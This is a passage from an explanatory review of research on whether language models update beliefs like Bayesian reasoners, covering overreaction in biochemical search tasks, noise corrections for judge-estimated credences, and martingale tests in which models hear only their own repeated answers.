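Tests of more recent models have produced the opposite sign. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 as they searched for good proteins, chemical reactions and materials. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a batch of experiments and then received real results from a published dataset.

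A judge model used the reasoning from each round to estimate the probability the searching model assigned to each available ingredient or setting being part of the best combination. The analysis covered 13,484 pieces of reasoning from 1,350 searches. In every round, the slope was negative and movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to new data. The first results moved beliefs roughly three times as much as later results did.

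Akke and colleagues noticed that noise alone could produce this pattern, so they corrected for it. (They credit the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 with detecting the bias during a search for bugs.) Their corrected slope uses the credence from one round earlier, bₜ₋₁, in place of the current one:

Cov(Δbₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁)

where Cov is the covariance and Δbₜ is the change from round t to the next. The error in the earlier reading has nothing to do with the errors in the later ones, so on average it drops out of both covariances. To check this, they simulated an ideal Bayesian and added noise to its credences. The ordinary slope was −0.035, which wrongly suggests overreaction, and the corrected slope was +0.002. A similar correction reduced its apparent excess movement from 0.024 to about zero.

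This correction handles independent noise better than He and colleagues did, but it fails if the judge repeats its mistakes from round to round. It also cannot be applied to the first change, because that change has no earlier reading.

The correction also can't separate overreaction from overconfidence at the start. A model with some knowledge of chemistry and too much confidence in it would have a negative slope even if it then updated correctly on every result. Akke and colleagues have some evidence against that explanation, because the slope was still negative in a version of the task with no chemistry. They gave the options names like "birch" and "Lamborghini", so the model had nothing to be overconfident about except patterns in the labels.

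A harder problem is that a model's reasoning about the next batch mixes its beliefs with its plans for what to try. A good experimenter may focus on one solvent in this round and another in the next without ever thinking either was likely to be best. If the judge mistakes such plans for beliefs, it will record too much movement in the model's beliefs. The judged credences correlated at 0.76 with those Akke and colleagues inferred from the experiments the models chose. They take this as support for the judge, but the same correlation would appear if the judge were mistaking plans for beliefs.

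Akke and colleagues suggest that their findings complement those of He and colleagues, with models entrenching when they only reason and overreacting when they get data. That may be right, but the two studies used different models, tasks and scoring methods, so the difference in sign could have several causes. A direct test would use one model and one set of questions, and compare how much the model's beliefs change after an hour of reasoning and after a new result.

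### Models that hear only their own answers

A test on language models can avoid using judges. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so on a multiple-choice question researchers can read off exactly how likely it is to answer A, B or C.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, asked two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, to answer the same question repeatedly in one continuous text, so that each answer could depend on the ones before it. Neither model got new data or wrote arguments, so the only new input each had was its own previous answers.

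This design also avoids Molavi's difficulty. The "evidence" is an answer sampled from the model's own probabilities, so by construction those probabilities match how often each answer will appear. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, and would give A 0.9 after answering A but 0.3 after answering B. Its average next probability for A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, not 0.6, so it fails the martingale condition whatever the right answer is.

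Kim and colleagues found a clear drift of this kind over roughly the first five answers, after which the average probabilities settled. An earlier paper, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), used more artificial tasks to test whether models satisfied the martingale condition when they continued simple random data. At best, they satisfied it only over a stretch proportional to the length of the data in the prompt.

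The experiment by Kim and colleagues is the cleanest of these tests, but it has the least to do with thinking, because repeating an answer is not the same as reconsidering the question. Some of the drift may also come from the strange request to answer repeatedly. Once Llama's probabilities had stabilised over long runs, the answer they favoured was right for only 50% of the questions in a test of common sense, compared with 78% when Kim and colleagues asked it directly. Starting the text with five answers that the model had given independently reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%.

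He and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to have a Martingale Score near zero. A model can achieve that without reasoning better, for example by never changing its credence. Kim and colleagues tried something similar, training their models so that the early probabilities would match the later ones, and the drift fell sharply. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the effect on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often answers are right, was mixed. For Llama with one starting answer, the calibration error fell on two sets of questions, from 0.154 to 0.123 and from 0.152 to 0.114, but rose from 0.170 to 0.194 on a set of school science questions.
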